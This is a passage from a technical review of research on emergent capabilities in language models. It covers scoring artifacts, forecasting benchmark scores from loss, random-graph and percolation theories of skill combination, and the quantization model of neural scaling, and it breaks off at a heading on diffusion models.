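*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that identical models trained from different random seeds split into clusters that were good and bad at addition. To test whether exact-match scoring caused the split, the researchers replaced it with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously, and the clusters remained. They then reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.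 When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the copies split into two clusters on MMLU loss as well as accuracy. Among weak models, clusters appeared in the loss that didn't appear in the accuracy. The split at 10% MMLU therefore can't be a side effect of grading, although copies made this way may vary more than models trained normally from the start.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided multiplication across tokens by using tasks with one-token answers. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, following ten training runs at each size. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, tended to come earlier in larger models,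 and never came in some of the smaller ones.

Scoring a whole answer as right or wrong can't explain these jumps, but gradual progress could still precede them. A rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand is a large improvement in log-probability but invisible on a plot of probability. The multiplication could also happen inside the network. Baherwani and colleagues found that one task, continuing a repeated sequence, required two attention patterns at once (an attention pattern determines which earlier tokens the network draws on).

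*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence and not others. That seems right. All-or-nothing scoring is more likely to be the cause of a sharp curve when the answer is long and the probability of each token improves steadily, as in the GPT-3 arithmetic experiments.

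### Whether smooth measures predict benchmark scores

A smooth metric can still be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this problem on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five model families in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they calculated the probability relative to the other available options, and it fell further when they scored the answers as right or wrong.

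Scores on individual multiple-choice questions are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 2%, but raises that of a wrong answer from 0.5% to 3%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though the correct answer has become more likely. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so although it smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, it does not make scores on individual questions predictable.

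*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether pretraining loss (the error in predicting text during training) predicts task scores. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) followed a smooth, predictable trend. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were very noisy or rose suddenly.

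Their standard was demanding, because a task passed only if its scores followed a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Even a clean S-shaped rise counted as a breakthrough, so a task could follow the product model exactly and still fail. The results also depended on the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another, where the questions had more answer options.

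Some later results are more encouraging. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits accuracy on standard benchmarks with a roughly S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing. Krajewski and colleagues used a power law to predict accuracy on twelve benchmarks with an average error of 2 points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. They also tested the approach Wei had hoped for, which first predicts a smooth measure such as loss and then predicts accuracy from it. This did worse than predicting accuracy directly from compute because the errors of the two steps compounded.

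Poor tuning may explain some of the irregularity in small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied training settings such as the learning rate. They found no scaling law for the loss when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. A forecaster who uses small, badly tuned models could therefore mistake the effects of tuning for a change in capability.

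Lourie, Cho and colleagues also rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size or architecture. If so, loss determines the score, but finding out the score may still require training a model to that loss. The Qwen experiment suggests that loss does not always determine the score. The 80 retrained copies had similar training losses, which formed a single cluster, but their MMLU results formed two clusters.

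## Random-graph theories of skill combinations

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) tried to work out a model's skills from its pretraining loss without describing how training works. They took the scaling law for loss as given, assumed that each text requires a random set of skills, and derived how competent a model must be at single skills and at combinations of them.

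### Skills, texts and competence

Their theory uses a bipartite graph, a network with two kinds of points in which every line joins one kind to the other. Here, one kind represents skills and the other represents pieces of text between a paragraph and a few pages long. A line joins a skill to a text if understanding the text requires the skill. Each text requires k skills, chosen at random.

Arora and Goyal defend treating skill combinations as random with the classic example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To interpret this sentence, a reader has to work out who "they" are, which requires understanding "because" and knowing something about councils and demonstrations. Another text with an ambiguous pronoun would need quite different skills alongside pronoun resolution.

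Each text comes with multiple-choice questions, such as who feared violence, to test whether the model has understood it. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on texts that need that skill. Its competence at a set of skills, called a skill tuple, is its success rate on texts that need all of them.

Competence at a skill here means the share of texts needing that skill that the model gets right, so a wrong answer counts against every skill the text needs, even if only one failed. It can therefore be lower than the subskill's success rate in the product model. If each text needs five independent skills that each work 98% of the time, the model gets about 90% of texts right, and its competence is 90% at each skill and at each pair of skills. This way of counting therefore explains part of the theory's main result, that competence at tuples of skills emerges almost as soon as competence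 at single skills. Arora and Goyal call the method conservative because it understates competence at single skills, and they chose it to avoid having to define what combining skills means.

### From loss to single skills

They use the scaling law that Google DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.61 reflects the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. Raising D from 100 billion to 1 trillion lowers the last term from 0.34 to 0.18, which changes the total loss only slightly but almost halves the part that more data can reduce. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's loss on the comprehension questions closely tracks its excess loss, the part above 1.61.

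A text counts as failed if the loss on its questions reaches one half. If the average loss on the questions is 2.5%, the share of failed texts, θ, is at most 5%.

The texts a model fails may depend on the skills they need, because the model has trained on text from the same source. We therefore can't treat the failed texts as a random sample, with failures spread evenly across skills. If the model fails 5% of texts, the average failure rate across skills is also 5%, but a fifth of the skills could have a failure rate of 25% and the rest a rate of zero.

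The proof rules out the worst of these cases by counting. It takes any set of failed texts and any set of skills making up a share α of the total, and asks how likely it is that random links would give those skills at least β times their fair share of the failures. That probability shrinks exponentially with the number of links. The number of possible sets of failed texts grows exponentially too, but if each text needs enough skills, the probability shrinks faster. A random graph then almost certainly contains no such pair of sets, and the guarantee holds whichever texts the model fails. The condition simplifies to

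kθ × KL(αβ‖α) > H(θ)

where H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1−θ) log₂(1−θ) measures how many sets of failed texts there could be, and KL(q‖p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1−q) log₂((1−q)/(1−p)) measures how unlikely it is that a share q of random links lands where only a share p should.

With eight skills per text, θ = 5% and α = 20%, the condition holds once β exceeds about 3.3, so at least 80% of skills fail on no more than about 16.5% of their texts. Repeating the calculation for other values of α gives what Arora and Goyal call a performance curve. Their example point, (0.8, 0.16), means that at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of at most 16%. The random links thus improve on the 25% bound that the average alone would give, though not enormously. If 10% of texts fail, the bound for 80% of skills rises to 31%.

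### From single skills to tuples

To extend the theorem to tuples of skills, Arora and Goyal combine texts at random into groups of k′. A group counts as failed if any text in it failed, so the share of failed groups is at most k′ times the share of failed texts. Each group needs k′k random skills, which they treat as k random tuples of k′ skills each. If a larger model cuts the loss by a factor of k′, its share of failed groups is no higher than the smaller model's share of failed texts, so the theorem gives k′-tuples the same performance curve that single skills had for the smaller model.

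Under the Chinchilla law, a tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves the excess loss, since 10^0.28 is about 1.9. If a model has a given guarantee for single skills, one such scale-up extends the same guarantee to pairs, two extend it to 4-tuples and three to 8-tuples, as long as texts require that many skills. Training compute grows with parameters times data, so each doubling of the tuple size takes about 100 times as much compute.

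The proof uses the same arithmetic as the product model does when errors are small. A tuple of k′ skills then has about k′ times the error of a single skill, so dividing each skill's error by k′ reduces the tuple's error to the single skill's original error. As in *Odds Law*, the sum of the errors is a valid upper limit even if failures are not independent, but it is useless when errors are large, because four skills with 30% error each give a limit of 120%.

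The theory contains no threshold. As in the earlier power-law example, competence at larger tuples of skills develops later, but its rise is no steeper. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually. Their guarantees are lower bounds, so actual progress could be faster.

Some recent scores also decline only slightly as tasks need more skills. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that combined two to seven skills and marked the responses out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 8.69 with two skills and 8.17 with seven, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.24 and 4.97. Because these scores are marks out of ten rather than success rates, they can't show whether errors grow in proportion to the number of skills.

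### Combinations that the training data cannot contain

Arora and Goyal also conclude from the corollary that a large enough model would have to combine skills it had never seen together. They connect this to Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus", the argument that children hear too little language to learn it from examples alone. Suppose there are 10,000 skills, and a model becomes good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold scale-ups, it has trained on 10 trillion tokens and, by the corollary, is good at most sets of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such sets. Even if every token introduced a new set, the training data would cover only one set in 250 trillion.

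In Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024), Geoffrey Hinton called this work the most rigorous case he had seen that GPT-4 is more than a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that stitches together text it has seen without regard to meaning. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, said the theory's assumptions were "not crazy by any means".

The counting is sound, but it assumes that the model is good at most of these sets, a premise that comes from the theorem, not from a measurement. The proof also needs far more texts than tuples, so it applies to a hypothetical supply of text that contains all the combinations. Low loss on what people actually write would not establish competence at combinations that nobody writes about. Arora's group later built Skill-Mix, which tests models directly on unusual combinations.

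Learning many combinations from a few of them is possible in principle. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied tasks made of T steps, each one of d operations, so there are dᵀ possible tasks. They proved that some learner can master an unseen task with at least 98% probability after training on about d ln(100dT) randomly chosen tasks, given unlimited examples of each. For four steps and ten operations, that is 83 tasks out of 10,000. In their experiments with a logic task, transformers (the type of network behind language models) generalised almost perfectly to unseen combinations when they wrote out the intermediate steps, but did little better than chance when they didn't. Choosing the training tasks at random also matters, because if an adversary picks them, a model can train on nearly all the combinations and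 still fail on the rest.

### Theories with a true threshold

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) keeps the graph but adds a learning process, which can produce a sudden change. In its model, a learner picks up a skill only from a text in which every other skill is already familiar. Each new skill may leave other texts with only one unfamiliar skill, which the learner can then pick up too. This cascade soon stops if there are too few texts, but with slightly more it runs through most of the skills.

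In Liao and colleagues' equations, the learner improves abruptly as the number of training texts per skill grows. If texts need three skills on average, the learner fails to understand 88% of new texts with 0.95 training texts per skill, but only 18% with 1.1. The threshold for this improvement rises to about 1.5 training texts per skill when texts need four skills on average, and to about 2.5 when they need five, because fewer texts start with a single unfamiliar skill. In Arora and Goyal's theory, by contrast, texts that need more skills give better guarantees. The results differ because Arora and Goyal hold the loss fixed, whereas Liao and colleagues derive the error from the learning process, so texts that need more skills can delay learning.

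Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, attribute the threshold to the connections between skills. Their model learns concepts from texts by the same kind of cascade and then acquires skills from concepts. Advanced skills also require simpler ones. Two skills become linked once they have appeared together often enough in the training data. The links are transitive, so if the model has combined A with B and B with C, it can also combine A with C. The model therefore succeeds at a task that needs several skills if a path of links joins every pair of them.

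When links form at random among S skills, random-graph theory gives a sharp result. If the chance of a link between any two skills is below 1/S, so that the average skill has fewer than one link, the network consists of small fragments. Above that point a giant component appears, a single connected cluster that contains a sizeable share of all skills. This share, γ, solves the equation

γ = 1 − e^(−pSγ)

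where p is the chance of a link and pS is the average number of links per skill. A task that needs m skills succeeds at least when all of them are in the giant component, which has probability γᵐ.

| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the giant component | Minimum success rate on a task with five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
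| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% |

The expression γᵐ is the product model with γ as every subskill's success rate. Multiplying the rates delays success but again doesn't make the rise steeper. The number of links must grow 2.4-fold for γ to rise from 10% to 90%, and 2.5-fold for γ⁵ to do the same. The product model needs subskills to improve together for a sharp rise, and the giant component provides this condition because all the subskills depend on the same network.

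Nayak and Varshney's curve for a task whose skills are all equally difficult looks like a step when plotted against model size. If the task mixes many levels of difficulty, the curve averages over steps at different model sizes and rises smoothly. If the levels fall into separate groups, the curve rises, flattens and rises again, so a plateau may precede another rise. The theory is difficult to refute unless someone has measured the skills' difficulty beforehand, because it can fit a step, a smooth curve or a plateau. Transitivity is also a strong assumption, since practice at combining arithmetic with cooking and cooking with poetry need not teach anyone to combine arithmetic with poetry. A later paper, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), uses a similar network to study how models search for skills while answering.

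### A percolation experiment

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) compares a threshold of this kind with the behaviour of a trained neural network. Percolation theory studies when random links form a cluster that spans a network. The researchers invented a small language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. Grammar rules set the word order, and other rules set which properties could go with which entities, just as a man can walk but a telephone can't. They trained a small GPT-style model on a continuous stream of new sentences. The model had to write sentences freely, put scrambled ones back in order, and build sentences from given words.

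The model learned in three phases. It mastered the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy on which subjects, verbs and objects go together jumped from almost zero to near perfect, and its scores on unscrambling and sentence building rose sharply soon afterwards. Its accuracy on descriptive properties stayed slightly above the 10% expected from guessing until around 10,000 steps, then climbed steadily to 30–35%. Remembering the pairs it had seen could explain an accuracy of at most 20%, so by then the model was also accepting valid pairs it had never seen.

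Lubana and colleagues explain this last phase by percolation. Each entity and property seen together add a link. Once enough links connect the members of a class into one cluster, the model can infer the missing pairs. For random links, the threshold is about the square root of the number of possible pairs (entities times properties), or around 4,000 links for 16.2 million pairs. The transition should therefore come later in proportion to the square root of the number of properties. When the researchers varied that number, the onset of the climb on descriptive properties moved as predicted.

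The experiment tested how the transition moves, but not when it should occur in absolute terms. The onset of unscrambling descriptive sentences moved with the number of properties to the power 1.5 instead of 0.5, and with twice as many entities the exponent was close to 2. The researchers have no explanation for this. The percolation model accounts for a change of slope followed by gradual growth, but not for the most dramatic jump, at 1,000 steps, which did not depend on the number of descriptive properties. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises the idea as a capability appearing if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates, which is a much stronger claim than this experiment supports.

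### How well the assumptions hold

All these theories treat skills as more random and more alike than they seem to be. *SkillEval* (2026) estimated which skills many language models had mastered. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but most of the 167 that had mastered divisibility had not mastered dice. Under a simpler definition of mastery, the order stayed the same for 983 pairs of skills and reversed for one. Such differences between skills are less of a problem for the general version of Arora and Goyal's theorem, which lets some skills be more common than others and implies that models tend to learn the common ones sooner. The results also fit Nayak and Varshney's levels, though dice problems may just be harder and not depend on divisibility.

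Texts probably don't combine skills independently, which is a greater difficulty for the theorem. Wei, Du and colleagues state that a few combinations are common and most are very rare, but they cite general work on such distributions and did not measure this one. Their training experiment gives some indirect evidence. They chose combinations from a map of which skills occur together in real data, trained models on 4,000 synthetic examples, and compared the results with a method that pairs skills at random. On a test of complex instructions, a base version of Llama-3-8B scored 23.0 with the mapped combinations and 19.7 with random pairing, while Mistral-7B scored 11.3 and 5.2. Combinations chosen only for diversity did worse than those that also had to be coherent. If skills cluster this way in natural text, a model could have a low average loss because it handles familiar combinations well,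 even if it handles others badly.

The link between loss and comprehension is also uncertain. Arora and Goyal prove that a suitable question exists for any prediction error, but it is an artificial question about whether the next word is in list A or list B. They acknowledge that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat on language tasks. Their theory also can't predict how quickly loss falls within a single field, so overall loss could drop because a model has improved on news articles while its mathematics has hardly changed. Lourie, Hu and Cho found an irregular relation between loss and scores on many of the tasks they reanalysed, which suggests that this matters in practice.

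Arora and Goyal leave out how training produces skills, and the later theories base their cascades on an analogy with decoding error-correcting codes. Nayak and Varshney also leave out training time. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) partly addresses these omissions with equations in which progress on one skill depends on the errors that remain on related skills. Under these equations, a skill can temporarily get worse during training, which none of the graph theories allows.

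The content of the training data matters too. Arora and Goyal predicted that, at a given loss, texts that need more skills teach skills more effectively, but they knew of no study that had tested this. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) trained new tokens to stand for particular skills, keeping the number of examples at 100,000 while varying how many skills the examples combined. Tokens trained on larger combinations generally worked better with held-out skills. Wei, Du and colleagues found that adding 500 two-skill examples to 4,000 single-skill ones raised a model's score on complex instructions from −22.75 to 23.91. Adding six-skill examples instead raised it to 27.19. A small amount of direct practice at combining skills produced most of the gain in that experiment, and a theory that starts from the average loss cannot represent such practice.

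## Skills learned one at a time: the quantization model

The product model explains how performance on a task can improve suddenly although its subskills improve gradually. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that a network learns each skill suddenly, and sets out to explain why its average error falls smoothly.

In the quantization model, a quantum (plural quanta) is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, named by analogy with Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might be the ability to retrieve a fact or carry out a procedure, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory assumes that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and that the network's performance depends only on which quanta it has. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The theory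 also assumes that the frequencies at which quanta are needed for prediction follow a power law.

### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

Rank the quanta from most to least used, and let pₖ be the share of predictions that depend on the kth one:

pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

The exponent α is positive, and a larger α makes the rare quanta rarer. Suppose that each prediction depends on a single quantum, and that its loss is b if the network lacks that quantum and a if the network has it. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

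Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions whose quantum is still missing. The tail of a power law sums to another power law, so the excess loss (the loss minus a) falls smoothly as n grows, even though the model learns each quantum all at once. If α is 0.4, the hundredth quantum removes only about 0.4% of the remaining excess loss, which is too little to see on a plot.

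A scaling law also requires a link between n and the resources used in training. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the excess loss falls as a power law in model size with exponent α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, a quantum that appears a tenth as often needs ten times as much data, and the exponent for data is only α/(α + 1). Michaud and colleagues derive the same exponent for training steps by assuming that a quantum's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency.

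Two 2026 papers build on this theory. In the original version, model size and data limit the number of quanta separately. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* combines the two limits in one formula, so that the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique data is available. *Olmo Hybrid* adds the assumption that some architectures can't express some tasks, and uses it to explain why more expressive architectures scale better.

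### The sparse parity experiment

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with a known set of skills. In a sparse parity problem, a network receives a string of zeros and ones and must predict whether the number of ones at a few particular positions is odd or even, without being told which positions matter. Their version had 500 subtasks, each with its own three positions out of 100, and extra bits marked which subtask applied. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4.

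The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, and the average over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law. In a similar experiment with 64 two-bit parities, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*) later found that the transition in the average loss was 22.6 times wider than the transition on the median subtask.

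The 2023 experiment fitted the theory less well in its details. A subtask that was ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than ten times, so the loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. Parity problems also make abrupt learning likely. Someone who knows only two of the three positions can do no better than guess, because the third bit is equally likely to be zero or one. The experiment therefore shows that abrupt learning can produce a smooth scaling law, but not that the skills in natural text are like parities.

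### Looking for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of natural text. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size. More often it improved at several sizes, which the theory can explain only if those predictions depend on several quanta. Borrowing terms from genetics, they called a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on many. This distinction makes the theory hard to refute, since a gradual curve counts as polygenic and a sudden one as monogenic. They acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some sudden drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

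They also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated the gradient for each one, the direction training would move the model's parameters to improve that prediction. Two predictions with similar gradients probably rely on the same part of the network. Grouping the tokens by gradient produced many coherent clusters, including one for continuing numerical sequences. Within most clusters, the model was predicting the same token each time, though usually for a consistent reason.

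If the theory is right, the sizes of these clusters should follow a power law that matches the scaling law for loss. The measured exponent was about −1.24, and the expected one was −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so any expected exponent between about −1.04 and −1.44 would have agreed with the measurement, which makes the agreement weak evidence. The same method gave about −1.1 on the parity data, where the true exponent was −1.4. They described the finding as tentative.

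### A task that needs three quanta

In this theory, each quantum contributes separately to the loss, and the contributions add up. A composite task that needs several quanta gives no partial credit for learning only some of them. Suppose one prediction in 100 depends on quantum A, one in 1,000 on B and one in 10,000 on C. A network learns each quantum after 10,000 relevant examples, and a missing quantum adds 1 to the loss on every prediction that depends on it.

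| Training tokens | Quanta the network has | Excess loss | Success on a task that needs A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 million | None | 0.0111 | 0% |
| 1 to 10 million | A | 0.0011 | 0% |
| 10 to 100 million | A and B | 0.0001 | 0% |
| Over 100 million | A, B and C | 0 | 100% |

More than 99% of the improvement in loss comes before the model has any success at the task. When it starts to succeed, the loss changes by 0.0001.

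The formula P = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ still holds, but every rate is either 0 or 1, so multiplying them doesn't make the task's curve any steeper. That curve is a step, with a 10–90 window of zero width however many quanta the task needs. A fourth quantum would delay the step if it were rarer than C and would otherwise change nothing. This is an extreme version of the case where the last missing subskill determines the whole curve.

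A benchmark score averaged over many questions can follow the product model even when each question goes from failure to success in one step. Suppose that each question needs three quanta drawn independently from a large pool, and that the network has learned a share f of the pool. It can then answer f³ of the questions, which matches the product model exactly. The score is 12.5% when f is 50%, 51% when f is 80% and 73% when f is 90%. It rises from 10% to 90% as the number of learned quanta grows 2.1-fold, whereas the same rise takes 9-fold growth if each question needs only one quantum. If all the questions depended on the same rare quantum, the score would instead jump when the network learned it. Similarly, Michaud and colleagues would expect gradual improvement on BIG-bench tasks whose quanta are far apart in the learning order and breakthroughs on tasks whose quanta are close together.

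The loss on a composite task can show progress that its accuracy doesn't. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks, each of which combined its own parity with one that all the tasks shared. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and otherwise 1. On one of the tasks, the loss levelled off near half a bit once the network had learned the task's own parity, and fell sharply when it learned the shared one. Always answering 1 is right 75% of the time, and knowing only one of the parities doesn't improve on this, so a plot of accuracy would have shown the second advance but not the first.

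### How later theories change the curve

In the original theory, each quantum is learned instantaneously. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) replaces this step with an S-curve derived from the equations of training. In its simplified network, the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters, one from each layer. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains why this product delays learning. Each parameter's rate of change is proportional to the size of the other, so both grow slowly while they are small. As one grows, it speeds up the other, and the skill then rises quickly. A single-layer network lacks this feedback and improves from the start.

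After T training steps, the strength of skill k as a share of its final value is

rₖ = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1)e^(−c pₖT))

where r₀ is its strength at the start and c depends on the learning rate and the network. Every skill follows the same curve, stretched in time by 1/pₖ. On a logarithmic axis a rarer skill rises later but no less steeply, while on a linear axis it also rises more slowly.

If strength is a success rate, the skills start at 1%, and C in the earlier example reaches 50% at 100 million tokens, then C passes 10% at about 52 million tokens and 90% at about 148 million. A and B are almost perfect by then, so the composite task follows the same curve as C. Its success rate takes almost a threefold increase in training to rise from 10% to 90%, instead of jumping in a single step.

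Nam and colleagues fitted c to a network that learned a single parity problem, then used it to predict when a network would learn each of five parities with different frequencies. The predictions were close, but the skills took longer than predicted to reach full strength, because several neurons share each skill and some of them learn slowly. The theory also predicts that a network that needs 800 examples of a skill will reach 10% strength with about 150 examples and 90% with about 790. Real networks changed more abruptly, possibly because they treat a few examples of a rare skill as noise. The theory doesn't include interactions between skills, so it can't describe a skill that depends on another.

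*Physics of Skill Learning* instead changes when skills are learned. It trained a network on two parity problems, one ten times rarer than the other, and the rarer one took only about twice as long to learn. Progress on the rarer problem took off just as the network finished learning the common one. This happens because of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Some optimizers use only the sign of the gradient and move every parameter by the same amount. The common skill determines almost all the signs until the network has learned it, so learning the rare skill has to wait, but then proceeds at full speed. Adam, a widely used optimizer, behaves partly like this, whereas plain gradient descent takes about ten times as long to learn a skill ten times rarer.

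In the simplest version of this theory, the time needed to learn the nth skill is proportional to n, regardless of how rare the skill is. If A, B and C were the only skills and A took 1 million tokens, the network would finish B at 2 million and C at 3 million, instead of 10 and 100 million. Performance on the composite task would stay at zero until 2 million tokens and then rise in a straight line, passing 10% at 2.1 million and 90% at 2.9 million. If the network had to learn many other skills before C, the rise would come later. The network learns skills strictly one at a time only when their frequencies differ greatly, and the learning periods overlap when the frequencies are more similar.

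The learning order can also depend on prerequisites. In another experiment in *Physics of Skill Learning*, a network learned two 2-bit parity problems together with a 4-bit parity problem that combined them. It started to make progress on the 4-bit problem right after mastering both 2-bit problems. Learning took much longer when the 4-bit problem used unrelated bits, so the network had evidently reused the 2-bit solutions in the original setup.

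Minniti and colleagues combine both influences in one rule, which defines a quantum's priority as how often examples require it, divided by how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned. Computing x⁸, for example, is much easier for a network that can already square a number. In their experiments, when a basic parity problem and a harder one built on it were about equally common, networks mostly learned the basic one first. They usually learned the harder problem first when it was five times as common.

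### Evidence that single abilities arrive abruptly

The evidence from language models is strongest for small, elementary abilities. Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models acquired one-token abilities at random times in different training runs. They also tested what limited the models before a jump in ability, by giving a model from just before the jump the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after it. This recovered most of the improvement, although the rest of the model was unchanged. The checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps, so most jumps took less than 1% of training.

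Experiments on smaller networks trained on artificial data showed where the delay came from. One task required the network to attend to a few cells in a long sequence. With sequences of 512-cell states, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned almost immediately when the researchers biased its attention towards the right cells. The delay therefore came from finding the right attention pattern, and the remaining computation was easy to learn.

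One of their results does not fit well with the idea that quanta are indivisible. Within a single training run, the jump came at different times for different examples of the same copying task. The attention heads that mattered overlapped much more than chance would predict, but only by 23% on average. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the model may learn separately how to copy and when to copy. More sophisticated abilities in larger models may develop differently.

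Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt changes without choosing an ability in advance. Their method splits the change in loss by example and by the direction in which the parameters moved, then groups examples whose loss fell at the same time along the same direction. This addresses the problem of polygenic predictions, because one example can belong to several groups. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by ordinary loss separated them only by digit position, while the new method also identified those that require carrying.

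This supports the view that a smooth curve can hide separate skills, but it is weaker evidence that each skill is learned suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual S-curve has such a point.

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found gradual progress behind some sudden drops in loss. They trained transformers on ten tasks, such as binary addition and searching a graph. On six of them, the loss barely improved or declined slowly over a large range of computing budgets, then fell rapidly. Using simple classifiers, the researchers found that the networks' internal activity already contained some of the intermediate results a standard algorithm would need, such as the carry digits in addition, before the loss fell.

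Most of these early features mattered. When the researchers erased the carry information from a network that had mastered 16-bit addition, its loss rose from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the tasks are all-or-nothing, so learning some of the necessary subroutines hardly reduces the loss until the network has learned the rest. This explanation is close to the product model, but the multiplication happens inside the network. Many of the early features also faded in networks trained with more compute, which conflicts with the assumption that scaling only adds quanta.

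### Telling the two explanations apart

Both theories predict that performance on a composite task can stay near zero and then rise sharply. But in the quantization model, the last subskill is learned abruptly, so performance would rise just as sharply even if the task needed only that subskill.

Measuring each subskill separately during a single training run could distinguish the product model from the quantization model. Suppose a task needs ten subskills and succeeds 10% of the time. If the subskills are equally good, as the product model's steepest case requires, each works about 79% of the time. If only one quantum is missing, nine subskills work almost every time and the tenth works about 10% of the time. This test requires closely spaced checkpoints and a continuous measure.

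Averaging over training runs would hide this evidence. As in the toy model of Okawa and colleagues, the averages can follow the product model even though no single run has a half-learned ability. Michaud and colleagues proposed checking whether the mean loss across random seeds falls smoothly. This check could expose noise in a single run, but a smooth mean would not rule out abrupt learning. The distribution across runs is more informative, because abrupt learning leaves most runs near 0% or 100% at a given time, while gradual learning leaves many in between.

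Researchers could also supply one missing ability and see how much the task improves. Under the product model, with ten subskills at 79%, perfecting one raises success only from 10% to 12.6%. If the task is instead missing a single quantum, supplying it should make the task work almost every time, and improving any other ability should do nothing. The attention experiment by Baherwani and colleagues resembles this test, and its result fell between the two predictions. Replacing one attention pattern was usually not enough, and replacing more raised the probability of the correct answer further. An ability that looks like a single quantum from outside can therefore be a composite task inside the network.

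## Combining visual concepts in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Developers train the model by adding noise to real images and having it predict that noise, usually given a caption or code that describes the image.

Testing the product model requires measuring each subskill separately throughout training. Simple images make this possible, and Okawa and colleagues did it with pictures of a single object.

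### Training on four classes out of eight

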